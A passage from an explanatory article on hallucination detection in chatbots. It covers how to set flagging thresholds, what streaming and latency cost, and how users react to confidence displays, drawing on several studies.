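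Even with open weights, some methods conflict with the software that makes models fast. Dentan and colleagues did not test a detector called FOCUS because it needs attention weights, which fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't make available. DRAGIN's retrieval trigger also uses attention weights, so it would have the same problem.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose that a chatbot writes a long answer with 40 claims, 4 of them wrong, and that a detector flags 80% of wrong claims and 20% of right ones. On average, it flags

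0.8 × 4 = 3.2 wrong claims

0.2 × 36 = 7.2 right claims

Its precision is 3.2 / 10.4, or about 31%. The user sees about ten warnings, and seven of them are false.

This is a fairly good detector. If the scores of right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.88, compared with 0.77 for CCP on the MUCH benchmark. It raises so many false alarms because the answer contains nine times as many right claims as wrong ones. The table shows how the same detector performs, under the same assumption, as the developer makes the threshold stricter.

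| Right claims flagged | Wrong claims flagged | True warnings | False warnings | Precision | Errors among unmarked claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 66% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 42% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 53% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 26% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 74% | 7.7% |

With the strictest threshold, the user sees one or two warnings and most are correct, but three of the four errors remain unmarked. The last column matters because users may assume that unmarked claims have been checked. Without a detector, 10% of the claims are wrong, and the strictest threshold lowers that only to 7.7% among the unmarked claims.

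Measured detection rates give similar results. At the rates Obeso and colleagues found with 10% false alarms, in an answer with 36 correct claims and 4 wrong ones, 44% of the claims flagged by their best probe would be wrong, compared with 25% of those flagged by token probability. Dentan and colleagues show a real answer with nine claims, where only the price, $1,699, was wrong. KTC gave the price a high score, while CCP also flagged several correct claims.

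The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If q is the probability that a claim is wrong, a warning is worthwhile when

q × (cost of a missed error) > (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be for a drug dose, the chatbot should flag every claim with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two are equally bad, it should flag only claims that are more likely wrong than right. This rule requires error probabilities that match the real error rate, and 1 minus the token probability usually doesn't match it. The developer first has to use labeled answers to convert the score into an error probability, as WEPR's final formula does.

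Checking the threshold also requires labeled answers. To estimate a precision of around 50% to within about 10 percentage points, a developer needs roughly 100 flagged claims. Ten answers of 40 claims each would supply them at the loosest threshold in the table, while the strictest would require about 70 answers, or 2,800 labeled claims. The developer would probably need more, because errors in the same answer are often related. The developer should also choose the threshold on one set of answers and measure its precision on another, since a threshold usually looks better on the answers used to choose it.

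Because precision depends on how common errors are, a threshold that works for one subject can fail on another. With the loosest threshold in the table, precision would be 63% on an obscure subject where 12 of 40 claims are wrong, but 9% on a familiar one where 1 of 40 is. In practice, the detection rates also change, because technical names, numbers and foreign words have different typical probabilities.

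A new model also needs a new threshold, because post-training can push most probabilities close to 1 and a different vocabulary splits the same name into different tokens. Moslonka and colleagues point out that the labels used to train a detector also depend on which model wrote the answers, since different models get different questions wrong.

Some services replace the model without changing its name. OpenAI switched the version behind "chat-latest", a model it offers developers, on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A developer using it would have to test the threshold again after each switch. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products.

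### Checking while the text appears

Chatbots usually stream their answers, so users see the text as the model writes it. A score for each token lets the chatbot mark a doubtful date before it finishes the sentence. KTC needs a complete claim, which is often only a few words, and WEPR can't score the whole answer until the last token.

To show warnings while an answer is being written, a detector also needs the probabilities to arrive with the text. The Pydantic library provides log-probabilities for Gemini only for requests that don't stream, although this may be a limit of the library and not of Google's service. With those requests, a detector could show its warnings only after the complete answer had arrived.

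Running a web search, a large entailment model or a rewrite takes much longer than generating a token. The delay for the user depends on whether the model waits for the result. For example, if a chatbot writes ten sentences at half a second each and waits for a two-second check after each one, the answer takes 25 seconds instead of 5.

| Arrangement | First text appears after | Whole answer appears after |
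|---|---|---|
| No checks | almost at once | 5 seconds |
| The model waits for each sentence's check | 2.5 seconds | 25 seconds |
| The model waits only for checks of three doubtful sentences | 0.5 or 2.5 seconds | 11 seconds |
| The model writes on, and each sentence appears once checked | 2.5 seconds | 7 seconds |

A token-level signal saves the most time in the third arrangement, but only with a strict threshold. If each sentence contains four claims and the detector flags 20% of correct claims, independently of one another, 59% of entirely correct sentences will trigger a check. If it flags 1%, only 4% of those sentences will.

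The fourth arrangement is nearly as fast as having no checks, as long as few sentences fail the check. If the second sentence contains an error, the check finds it three seconds after the start. By then, the model has written four more sentences, and the chatbot may have to discard all four if they build on the error. The computation used to write them is wasted, but the user never sees them.

A chatbot that streams its text without waiting sometimes finds an error that is already on the screen. It can mark the claim and leave it in place, replace it, or add a correction at the end. Marking is the safest choice when many warnings are false, because the user keeps the original text. Replacing the claim leaves a cleaner answer, but the user may already have read or copied the old version and may not notice the change. Later sentences that depend on the claim would also have to change. A correction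 at the end is easy to miss, but it is the only option in a spoken answer, because the chatbot can't take back what the user has heard.

Users read more slowly than the chatbot writes, which gives it some time to correct a sentence before they reach it. The ten sentences might contain 190 words, which take about 48 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, while the chatbot finishes writing them in five. If it corrected the sixth sentence after seven seconds, the user would usually not have reached it yet. The user would usually have read the first sentence before a correction arrived, so a chatbot could hold back just the opening of an answer and stream the rest.

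Developers can send extra instructions to the GPT-6 models while they are working, and OpenAI gives a correction as an example. A separate fact-checker could use this feature to report an error during an answer. The feature preserves the work already completed, so the developer would still have to decide what to do with the wrong sentence on the screen. Varshney and colleagues and Ko and colleagues, who tested repairs to single sentences, judged only the finished text, so their results don't show how people react when a sentence changes while they're reading it.

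### How people respond to confidence displays

A correct warning is useful only if it leads people to doubt or check the right claim. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied how people in the United States respond to confidence displays and source labels. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151 participants.

The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at pictures of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine, with a confidence label or percentage below each reply. All wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the figure meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so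 she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during their interview. A raw token probability shown as a percentage would add another meaning.

The survey covered adults who use AI at least once a month. Nearly 95% verified chatbot answers some of the time, mostly by looking for more information online or reading the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. Still, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-playing and games. This supports a looser threshold for showing warnings on medical answers than on casual ones.

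In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a question and answer about houseplant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was wrong in half of the conditions, and one wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw source icons, a "high" or "low" confidence label, a more prominent version of that label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with cautious or confident wording. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and then rated the chatbot again.

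People rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.77 for answers with a high-confidence display and 3.62 for those with a low-confidence display. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively, so the display affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect. The low-confidence display was a weak warning, since the average rating with it was still above the middle of the scale.

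The indicator's format made little difference. Most interviewees had preferred percentages, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust, slightly below plain labels and source icons. Many ratings with an indicator did not differ significantly from those without one. People trusted the medical answers less than the others.

Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. Among those who had seen a confidence display, trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Trust fell further on average when the display had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that a cautious indicator may be better than an overconfident one. Part of the larger fall may have occurred because high-confidence displays had raised the first ratings.

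It is not surprising that the effects disappeared, because a confidence display adds nothing once people know the answer. Real users often never learn the answer, so even a small initial effect could matter. The experiment also can't show whether an accurate detector would help people find errors. It paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers, so the displays carried no information about correctness. Each display also covered a whole answer, whereas a token-level detector can point to a single date.

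One interviewee suggested that the chatbot could highlight or bold the doubtful parts and ask the user to check them. Warren and colleagues review earlier experiments with this approach, which had mixed results. In one by Do and colleagues, highlighting parts of an answer according to how factual they were made it easier for people to check the answer and increased their trust. In another, highlighting uncertain parts made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but more likely to reject correct ones. False alarms would lead people to reject correct information in this way. If seven of ten highlighted claims are right, a user who distrusts every highlight will reject seven true claims for every three false ones.

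The choice of what to highlight also matters. In an experiment on code completions by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighting low-probability tokens did little to help programmers. They finished faster when the highlights marked the parts they were likely to edit, as predicted by a model trained on programmers' actual edits, and they preferred these highlights. Raw probability probably did worse because programs also contain harmless unlikely tokens, such as arbitrary variable names.
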